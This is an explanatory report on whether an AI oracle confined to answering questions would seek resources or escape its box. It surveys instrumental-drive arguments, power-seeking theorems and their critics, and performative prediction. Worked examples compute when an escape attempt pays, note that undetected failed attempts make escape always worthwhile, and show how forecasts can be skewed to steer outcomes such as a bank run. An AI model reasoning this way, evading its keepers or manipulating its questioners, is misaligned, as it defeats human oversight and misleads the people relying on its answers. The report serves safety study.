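# Would an AI built only to answer questions try to escape its confinement?

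## What an oracle is, and why it might have drives at all

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI whose only intended way of affecting the world is to answer questions. The design appeals to people who worry about machines more intelligent than themselves, because it seems to leave every decision to a human, who can act on the machine's answers or ignore them. People have long disagreed about whether such an AI would limit itself to answering questions.

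Suppose a research group runs an oracle on a rack of computers in a locked room, with no network connection, and asks it whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The machine works for a week and finds nothing. More computers would help, and there are millions of them outside the room. Would that affect what the machine does next?

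Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, raised nearly this case in May 2011, in emails to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn proposed a test question for designers of seemingly safe oracles. He wanted them to name the mechanism that guarantees a computation without harmful side effects when the oracle is asked something really hard, such as whether P equals NP or whether a given program ever halts. He assumed that the oracle prefers a future in which the question has an answer, has powerful sub-systems working towards that future, and possibly knows the laws of physics better than people do. Karnofsky replied that this sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe, but he had in mind a program that simply reports.

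Tallinn's test depends mainly on the assumption that the oracle prefers one future to another. We need some vocabulary to discuss where such a preference might come from and what would follow from it.

### Oracles, agents and boxes

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions." The definition should include the word "intended," because it describes what the builders want from the machine rather than everything the machine could physically do. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, adds that an oracle is never causally isolated, since questions go in and answers come out. The questioner is the person who asks the questions and reads the answers.

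The same entry credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His classification sets oracles beside genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The classes differ in what people ask of a system and leave open what goal, if any, the system has. (Computer scientists also use "oracle" for something unrelated. As Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains, an oracle in the theory of computation is an imaginary black box that instantly computes some function, possibly one that no real machine could compute.)

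Confinement, or "the box", means the limits on hardware, data and communication that the builders want the oracle to stay within. In the example, these are the rack, the locked door and the missing network connection. Being an oracle and being boxed are separate ideas, though Arbital remarks that people often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat studying one as studying the other. A company could put an oracle on the open internet, and a laboratory could lock up an AI that it never intended to question.

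An agent is a system that selects actions for their expected results and carries them out. The usual way to make "for their expected results" exact is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. For each available action the agent multiplies the number of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

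EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An AI's behavior depends heavily on exactly what its utility function scores. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. The robot has to play chess if its utility function scores games won in the world, but if the function scores the number in the register, the robot can do better by raising that number directly, without playing.

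"Goal", "preference" and "motive" are shorthand for this kind of ranking and imply nothing about feelings. "Intelligence" in this literature mostly refers to skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

### Instrumental drives

An agent may seek computers, survival or freedom even if its utility function includes none of them. Omohundro (2008) made the best-known early argument for this in *The Basic AI Drives*. He calls certain tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

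His standard example is the chess robot, which he chose because its goal seems harmless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, it has time for ten games, and it wins each with probability 0.6. If it plays all ten, its expected total is six wins. If it instead spends the time of two games improving its algorithms and then wins each of the remaining eight with probability 0.9, its expected total is 7.2. The robot will therefore improve its algorithms, although its utility function does not mention self-improvement. If the improvement raised its chances only to 0.7, the expected total would be 5.6, and the robot would play all ten games instead. It has a drive to improve itself only when doing so increases its expected wins.

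Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument for AI drives to the claim that an agent should try to improve its algorithms if doing so would help it play better chess. He applies the same logic to committees, companies, bacteria and anything else that is trying to accomplish something.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence that it cares about the people questioning it. But we may still be able to predict some of its intermediate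 aims without knowing its final goal.

Three of these aims matter most for an oracle:

- Resources: with more space, time, energy and matter, an agent can achieve almost any goal more fully.
- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists tomorrow can act tomorrow to bring its goal about.
- Keeping its goal: an agent whose goal somebody changes will work for something else from then on, which counts as a loss by the goal it has now.

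In the transcript of a 2008 talk on his paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that unless the chess robot's designers are very careful, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. He also considered a partial form of confinement, in which the builders use the operating system to keep the AI away from its own machine code. He predicted that if changing the code would serve its goal, a truly intelligent system will treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the computing that it cannot do itself.

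Bostrom's version is more guarded, and he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that people sometimes resist with willpower. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The word is still common, and this report uses "instrumental drive" to mean a tendency to seek something because it helps with almost any goal, not for its own sake.

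Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to these drives. Omohundro mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, which self-preservation doesn't help achieve. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent might also have reason to change its own goal, for instance to make a promise that others can verify, or because storing a rarely needed part of the goal uses resources that are worth more than that part. And an agent may do best not to pursue resources that are hard for it to acquire or that rivals already hold.

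Even an AI with a modest goal can have reason to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility and using resources doesn't sacrifice anything it values. Bostrom says that a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would also, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. Its goal is to produce information, which makes it fairly close to an oracle.

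Philosophers still dispute how far the general thesis holds. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, has used decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were picked at random.

Omohundro also explains why an AI would have a utility function at all, using the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann. He reads the theorem as showing that an agent can lose resources for no benefit unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, paying for fuel and never ending up anywhere better. A system able to examine and rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws, so he expects advanced AIs to become more like utility maximisers over time, whatever form they started in.

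Bostrom is less convinced by arguments of this type. He argues that an agent loses little by holding somewhat inconsistent probabilities if it expects to meet no clever bookmaker or simply declines to bet, and it saves the effort of correcting them. His objection concerns probabilities rather than circular preferences, but it also weakens the general claim that an intelligent system must eventually correct all its irrationalities. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments both start from a system that already has a goal and picks actions to serve it. An oracle may or may not be such a system, so the arguments may not apply to it.

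### Three machines under one name

In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He proposed that developers build "tools", programs that work out which action would best meet a stated aim and display that action instead of taking it. He insisted that a tool was not an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was a hostile AI "trapped in a box", with its own utility function and human keepers who hoped to control it by force. He acknowledged another reading, in which the designers build the utility function so carefully that the AI "wishes" to answer helpfully.

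Forum readers soon disagreed about what "oracle" meant. One said Karnofsky had mistaken the standard meaning for the unusual one. According to this reader, an oracle was an AI whose utility function was to answer questions, and the word had never meant a boxed AI with just any utility function. Another replied that this was irrelevant, because Karnofsky was trying to describe something that fit neither definition.

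They were arguing about three different machines, and the question of escape looks different for each of them.

One kind of oracle is an AI with some unrelated goal, which people keep in a box and question. Suppose its utility function counts paperclips. Nearly all the paperclips it could ever make would be outside the box, and it would value answering questions about P and NP only as a means to that goal, perhaps because good answers earn the trust of the people who could let it out. It has an obvious motive to leave, so the only open question is whether the box will hold it.

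Forum readers usually took "oracle" to mean an AI whose goal is to answer well. LessWrong's entry calls this a "True Oracular AI". This report calls it a goal-directed oracle, meaning an oracle that chooses what to do by how well the expected result meets a goal, such as a correct answer. Tallinn was describing this kind of machine when he wrote of an oracle "maximizing the probability that the answer is true". Because its goal concerns only its answers, a goal-directed oracle seems to have no reason to act outside its confinement. The main question about oracles is whether it would nonetheless have reason to seek more computers, more data, influence over its questioners or a way out.

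Karnofsky's tool AI is a program that calculates and displays results, with no goal for what happens afterwards. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but does not drive the car. Writers have never agreed on whether such a program counts as an oracle. Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that he thought of it as a form of oracle, but a year later he distinguished the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher who answered his article, preferred the term "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Later, Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* treated tool AI as a kind of oracle and used "agent" as the opposite of both.

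LessWrong's entry states that a system with no goals that only answers questions is by definition not an AI, only a calculator of outputs from inputs. This definition settles without argument the question Karnofsky wanted to debate in 2012, which was whether a calculator as capable as the agents people worried about could exist.

The boxed paperclip counter, the tool and the goal-directed oracle all take in questions and print answers. Their answers might be identical on most days, so a user could not easily tell them apart. They differ in what determines the output. The paperclip counter prints whatever text it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. The tool prints the result of its calculation, regardless of what the reader does with it. The goal-directed oracle does whatever it predicts will lead to the best answer, which could include actions other than printing text.

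## Why a better answer could call for more resources and a way out

People who worry about goal-directed oracles think that getting more computers could help an oracle give a better answer, and that it may have to leave its box to get them. Their argument has five steps, each resting on a premise that someone could deny.

1. The oracle's goal is a correct answer. The premise is that the system really does choose between actions by their expected results. A program that runs a fixed calculation and prints whatever comes out never compares actions, so the argument does not apply to it.
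2. More computation, data or time would raise the chance of a correct answer. This depends on the question. Nobody needs a second computer to multiply 7 by 8, but a machine that has spent a week on P and NP without result could use a great many.
3. There is more of these things outside the box. That is plainly true of computers and data. It is true of time as well if the keepers plan to end the run at some point, because a copy running elsewhere could carry on.
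4. The oracle can represent the outside resources and take steps towards them. Its picture of the world has to include its own hardware and the machines beyond the room. The actions it considers also have to include at least one that leads there, such as exploiting a flaw in the operating system or talking a guard round.
5. Nothing in the goal counts against taking those steps. The premise concerns what the utility function leaves out. A function that scores only the answer subtracts nothing for stolen computers or injured people. It does count anything that makes a correct answer less likely, including the risk of getting caught.

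If all of this holds and the risk is small enough, the oracle expects a better answer from trying to get the resources than from staying confined, so it tries to get them. It doesn't have to dislike confinement or value its own survival for that.

An oracle can seek resources without escaping. It could print a request for another rack, and if the keepers agree, it has what it needs. The argument therefore supports escape only where the oracle expects to do better by leaving than by asking. That is easy to imagine with P and NP, since the keepers might grant a few more racks but would not hand over every computer on Earth.

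### Early versions of the argument

Tallinn raised this worry with Karnofsky in a phone call on 10 May 2011, a week before he sent his test question about P and NP. According to the account they later wrote up together, Karnofsky asked why nobody could build a computer that works out what the world would look like after different actions and just reports it. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe. For example, it must not "turn the entire planet into computronium" (matter arranged for computing) to produce the answer or check it. He pointed to the many species that humans have killed off as a side effect of their activity. Karnofsky called this fair but thought it added another assumption, that the first very powerful AI would be a program that rewrites its own code.

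Tallinn's mention of testing means the argument also applies after the oracle finds an answer. A machine that is 99% sure of its answer can still use more computers to become surer, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

The one-sentence test question of 17 May contains most of the premises. The first is that the oracle prefers a future with an answer. If it also knows physics better than people do, it might find ways out that its builders had not thought to close. Tallinn also asked for a *really* hard question, the kind for which extra resources are most useful. One of his examples was whether a given program ever halts. A machine can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but if the program never stops, running it for longer never proves that. An oracle that relied on this method would always have a use for more time.

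Karnofsky's one-line answer did not dispute this reasoning, only whether it applied to the program he had in mind.

In the same email, Tallinn wrote that nearly every AI system includes sub-functions whose explicit goal is to maximise something, a complication the five steps leave out. He concluded that a safe system and all its parts would have to settle for enough of whatever they pursued. On this view, the resource argument could apply to a component even if the whole program had a modest aim.

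In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described a related danger, in which the oracle seizes resources to build a better version of itself. If the better version runs somewhere else, the original machine can stay where it is.

Other writers have used the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent told to prove it. Such an agent might rationally turn the planet, along with everyone on it, into computational resources. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the machine converts the whole solar system. The example works well because the task looks harmless and purely intellectual, and because nobody knows how much computation a proof would take.

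### When an attempt is worth the risk

These stories leave out the chance that the attempt fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle has one question to answer. If it stays in its box, it will answer correctly with probability p0. If it gets out, it will answer correctly with the higher probability p1. An attempt to get out succeeds with probability s. If the attempt fails, the keepers switch the machine off and there is no answer at all. Staying is then worth p0 and trying is worth s × p1, so the attempt pays when

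s × p1 > p0, or equivalently s > p0 / p1.

With p0 at 0.60 and p1 at 0.99, the oracle should try to escape only if its chance of success is above about 61%. If its confidence in its answer is already 0.99 inside and could reach 0.999 outside, it needs a chance of about 99%, because it would be risking a nearly certain answer for a very small improvement.

A machine built only to answer questions may have more reason to escape when the question is very hard. Suppose it has a 1% chance of settling whether P equals NP on its own hardware and a 50% chance with the world's computers. A 2% chance of getting out is then enough to make an escape attempt as good as staying, even if a failed attempt leaves it no chance of answering.

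Changing the goal makes an even larger difference. Suppose the oracle's utility is the total number of questions it answers correctly. Inside the box, it will get 1,000 questions before the keepers retire it, and at 0.60 accuracy it expects 600 correct answers. Outside, it could work through a million questions, and at 0.99 accuracy it expects 990,000 correct answers. The threshold falls to 600 / 990,000, or about 0.06%.

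All these figures assume that failure forfeits everything. If a failed attempt costs nothing, because nobody notices it and the machine simply goes back to work, then trying is worth s × p1 + (1 − s) × p0. That is more than p0 for any s above zero, so any chance at all makes the attempt worthwhile. In between, suppose a failed attempt leaves the oracle with some reduced probability f of a correct answer. The threshold is then

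s > (p0 − f) / (p1 − f).

If failure wastes a little time and lowers the oracle's chances from 0.60 to 0.55, the attempt pays whenever s is above about 11%.

| Goal | Expected result inside | Expected result outside | After a failed attempt | Attempt pays if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.60 | 0.99 | No answer | 61% |
| One correct answer, nearly certain already | 0.99 | 0.999 | No answer | 99% |
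| One correct answer to a very hard question | 0.01 | 0.50 | No answer | 2% |
| As many correct answers as possible | 600 | 990,000 | No answers | 0.06% |
| One correct answer | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 11% |
| One correct answer | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0% |

An oracle that has one moderately hard question and is closely watched will often do best to stay confined. A deadline can make staying the better choice even when escape is certain to succeed. Suppose the answer is due in an hour and escaping takes fifty minutes. If the oracle would reach an expected accuracy of only 0.55 with ten minutes on outside computers, but 0.60 with the full hour on its own hardware, it does better to stay.

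An open-ended goal, such as giving as many correct answers as possible, gives the machine more reason to escape. The number of correct answers it can give outside can grow almost without limit, while the number it can give inside is fixed. The keepers' plan to retire the machine would also hinder this goal, because every question after that date counts as a loss. This is one reason several proposals for safer oracles limit what the goal counts.

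The keepers have some control over these numbers. A stronger box lowers s, and monitoring gives a failed escape serious consequences for the oracle where it would otherwise have had none. Giving the oracle more computers inside the box raises p0, so it has less to gain by escaping. But s is the oracle's own estimate, and an overconfident oracle might attempt an escape that a better-informed one would not.

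The calculation also assumes that an action serves a goal when it raises the probability of achieving it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophical paper on Bostrom's version of the argument, points out that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and considers whether accounts based on probability can support the dangerous conclusions. The example avoids this question because it defines the oracle's utility function as the probability of a correct answer or the expected number of correct answers. A system whose goal had a looser connection to its actions would need a different calculation.

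### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The threshold depends on the system's exact goal, which its builders may not know. Turner and his co-authors therefore asked what would be true for most goals. They use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward on the next step counts compared with the same reward now.

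In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a junction. It can enter the room on the left, enter the room on the right, or go to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stop for good, while the left-hand room has only one.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

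POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is a state (not the chance of escape, as in the previous example), V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot change. E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept the reward there, which averages 1/2. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two places, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3.

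Their central results identify which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the action is better than the alternative in at least as many of the shuffled versions as it is worse. Suppose the left-hand room is left out and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. It then has three possible resting places, shutdown and the two in the right-hand room. Three different rewards can be assigned to these places in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the agent does better to stay on. If there were 999 resting places besides shutdown, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand.

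The same reasoning applies to larger environments. In the video game *Pac-Man*, the player can reach thousands of different situations by staying alive but only one by walking straight into a ghost. Turner and colleagues show that patient optimal players still tend to avoid immediate death when the scoring changes but the rules stay the same, even though most of the possible scoring systems look nothing like the real one.

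If an oracle could do everything outside the box that it could do inside, and more, similar reasoning suggests that most reward functions favour getting out. But the theorems are about optimal policies in environments with finitely many states and the right kind of symmetry. Turner and colleagues note that in real tasks the agent often can't observe the whole situation, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Extrapolating from the theorems, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

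They also show that the optimal move can be one that gains less power. In one small environment with random rewards, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet moving to the less powerful state is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. The more powerful state gives access to more places, but going there is a detour for most of those reward functions.

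The assumption of optimality may matter less than it seems. A system that picks at random among all plans above some standard of quality isn't optimal, but if most of those plans start by keeping options open, it will usually pick one that does. The larger gap for an oracle is that the theorems are about most goals, so we can't tell from them whether "answer this question correctly" is among the majority that favour leaving or the minority that don't. If the chance of a correct answer is 99% inside and 99.9% outside, and the chance of getting out is 90%, that goal is in the minority.

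### Useful to have, rational to pursue

The sharpest objection to the general argument closely fits the oracle's case. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that resources would be valuable to an agent, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help with his own ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. He also gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind or hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

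By this objection, a hard question and the existence of more computers outside show only that the oracle would be better off with those computers. Whether it should try to get them depends on the risks and delays, as in the threshold calculation. The milk example is a pure case of a goal with a deadline.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer when nobody knows what the agent wants. It is weaker against the argument about oracles, because what the oracle wants is one of that argument's premises. If the oracle cares only about a correct answer, then effort, theft and harm to others are not drawbacks to it. Delay and failure still are,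 but a more capable machine can probably reduce both.

Gallow also calculates what an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Given two actions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Given n actions, it will choose any particular one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so each of three actions has at least a 25% chance. These results differ from those of Turner and colleagues partly because Gallow lets the agent care about what it does as well as where it ends up. Gallow objects that Bostrom's machine for calculating the digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to repurpose people's atoms.

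Gallow still finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires (at least in many simple cases), and towards choices that allow more choices later. He illustrates the last with an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another prize tomorrow. An agent with random desires is unlikely to prefer the first prize to every later one, so it will probably wait.

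This resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow warns against reading it as a drive to survive. Suppose the agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it and otherwise offers the same choice again. The bias towards later choices makes it more likely to play. The bias against leaving things to chance may also make escape less likely, since the result of an attempt depends on how the keepers react. And an action can remain unlikely even when a bias raises its probability. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round ones, but hardly anyone will say 500,000,000.

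How much this matters for oracles depends on how the oracle gets its goal. Nobody would pick that goal at random from all possible desires, and Gallow allows that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it. If the builders get a machine that wants correct answers, they can work out its incentives directly. The assumption of randomly drawn desires is relevant mainly when the builders have no idea what their machine wants.

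### How far the pursuit would go

A goal-directed oracle might break out to rent one more server or to take over the planet, and evidence that it would seek some extra resources isn't evidence that it would seek total control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

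Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar point using nation-states. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They are sympathetic to this reasoning and say that the exact strength of convergence arguments is still being investigated.

Thorstad has a separate objection to the theorems. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. These states stand for internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than either room, so by the logic of the theorems most reward functions favour going there and staying. Builders could then make an agent harmless just by adding enough of these states. A defender might reply that any sophisticated agent would see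 all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting states that led to the conclusion about shutdown.

He also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. If those rewards make shutdown best, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of them would have kept it running. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only when we have no other information, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

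These objections weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the argument about escape. A machine that leaves its box to use one more data centre has escaped, even if it never threatens anyone. The oracle's incentive to leave depends on its particular goal and the odds it faces, not on whether counting states is a sound method.

Thorstad's bank example bears more directly on oracles, because it challenges the premise that nothing in the goal counts against escape. An oracle that cares only about correct answers has, by stipulation, no scruples. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would have such narrow goals. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused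 and said that its goal would be to save lives. This suggests that a system can understand an instruction without reading it so literally that people would die. It is weaker evidence about what such a system would do if it had the means to act, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

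## How an answer can change the thing it is about

A confined oracle still affects the world, because people read its answers and act on them. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, some depositors will withdraw their money, and the bank becomes more likely to fail. The builders can't remove this influence by keeping the answers from everyone, because the oracle would then be useless.

A goal-directed oracle that aims at accuracy can raise its score by learning more about the world, but also by giving answers that make the world easier for it to predict. It can do the latter without acquiring extra computers or escaping its confinement.

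The best-known way an answer can change its subject is through a self-fulfilling prediction. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define this roughly as "a prediction that brings about its own truth", and they argue that automation worsens the problems with such predictions. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast can also make itself false, as when drivers crowd onto a road because a traffic service predicted it would be quiet.

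An oracle could also steer its questioners towards easy questions so that it gets more answers right. As an invented example, suppose it answers 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and will receive 100 questions this month, half of them hard. It expects 79.5 correct answers. If a discouraging reply to the first hard question leads people to ask only ten hard questions out of the 100, it expects about 95, even if it loses a point for that reply. One LessWrong commenter described an extreme case in which the oracle cuts out the humans and asks itself the easiest possible questions as fast as it can. An oracle whose goal covers only the current question gains nothing by influencing later ones.

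The remaining route is to make the world easier to predict. Forecasts of inflation, crime and mortality all affect what people do, and some of the resulting worlds are more predictable than others. At the extreme, "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one," as Hudson (2024) writes in *Joint Scoring Rules*. The paper warns that an AI that maximises predictive accuracy has an incentive to push towards the more predictable worlds, whether or not anyone would want to live in them.

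### Proper scoring rules and a bank run

People who pay or train forecasters usually use a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if they always expect a worse score for reporting anything else.

Squared error, also called the Brier score, is strictly proper. The forecaster announces a probability q, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (q − y)². If the event's true probability is p, the expected penalty is

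p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

On the right-hand side, (q − p)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the event is. A forecaster who can't affect the event can only reduce the gap between q and p, so they do best by announcing q = p. The guarantee of honesty depends on the forecaster being unable to affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point to a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly lists this as an assumption.

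Now suppose that depositors read the forecast. If the oracle announces a probability q of a bank run, the true probability becomes

p = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Even a forecast of zero leaves a 10% chance of a run, and a forecast of certainty produces a run nine times out of ten. Putting this value of p into the expected penalty gives

0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

| Announced probability | True probability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected squared error |
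|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A forecast of 0.5 is the only one that matches the probability it produces, but it has the highest expected error. Announcing 0 instead adds 0.01 to the expected error for inaccuracy but removes 0.16 because the bank's fate becomes much less uncertain. Announcing 1 gives the same expected error as announcing 0. The oracle therefore scores equally well whether its forecast makes the bank likely to survive or likely to collapse, and in both cases it scores better than it would with the honest forecast.

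Much of this comes from the strength of the oracle's influence. If the true probability were 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast the oracle announces, the honest forecast would still be 0.5 and would have the lowest expected error. But weak influence doesn't guarantee honesty. If the true probability is 0.225 + 0.25q, the honest forecast is 0.30, with an expected error of 0.21. The oracle can lower its expected error slightly, to 0.205, by announcing 0.20. The true probability is then 0.275, so the forecast understates the danger by 7.5 percentage points.

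### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that these examples are typical. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public, and they treat fixed points as the standard of honesty. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. If the relation between forecast and event varies smoothly and is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, at least among forecasts that give every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

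They also limit how large the misreport can be. For squared error and an event that either happens or doesn't, their limit amounts to

|p − q| ≤ L × |q − 0.5|,

where L is the most the true probability can move for each unit of change in the forecast. In the example with L = 0.25 and an announcement of 0.20, the limit is 0.075, which is exactly the size of the misreport. In the bank-run example L is 0.8, so the limit at q = 0 is 0.40, but the forecast misses by only 0.10. With influence that strong, the true probability follows the forecast closely, while the forecast itself cannot go below 0 or above 1.

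Their simulations with five possible outcomes used 1,000 randomly generated linear relations between forecast and event, and 948 of the runs finished. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's list of probabilities and the true list averaged 0.100. These are toy cases, and nobody knows how closely real audiences resemble them.

A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as anyone likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Somebody might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 and a few cents for it near 1/2, and an AI trained this way might become much worse at forecasting near 1/2. With three or more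 outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, and the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) reached a similar conclusion about strictly proper scoring rules in a model of yes-or-no events. Chan then added audits to the model and found a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

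There may also be several honest forecasts of the same event. In another bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, readers respond to a newspaper's AI in a more complicated way. If the AI announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, that would become the true chance. The expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so an oracle scored on squared error would have a reason to avoid 60% even if it never misreported. It would have no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

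### Learning about the world and steering it

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves because people react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is still right after everyone has read it and reacted.

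Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning in 2020 with *Performative Prediction*. A performative prediction is one that influences what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the work that followed, describe two standards that Perdomo and colleagues defined for a good model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that appear after its own release.
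- A model is performatively optimal if its error after release is as low as any model can achieve, counting each model's effect on the data.

In the bank-run example, a forecast of 0.5 is stable because, once it is public, half of such banks suffer a run, and no other number fits that frequency better. The optimal forecasts, however, are 0 and 1. When predictions don't affect outcomes, the stable model is also the optimal one.

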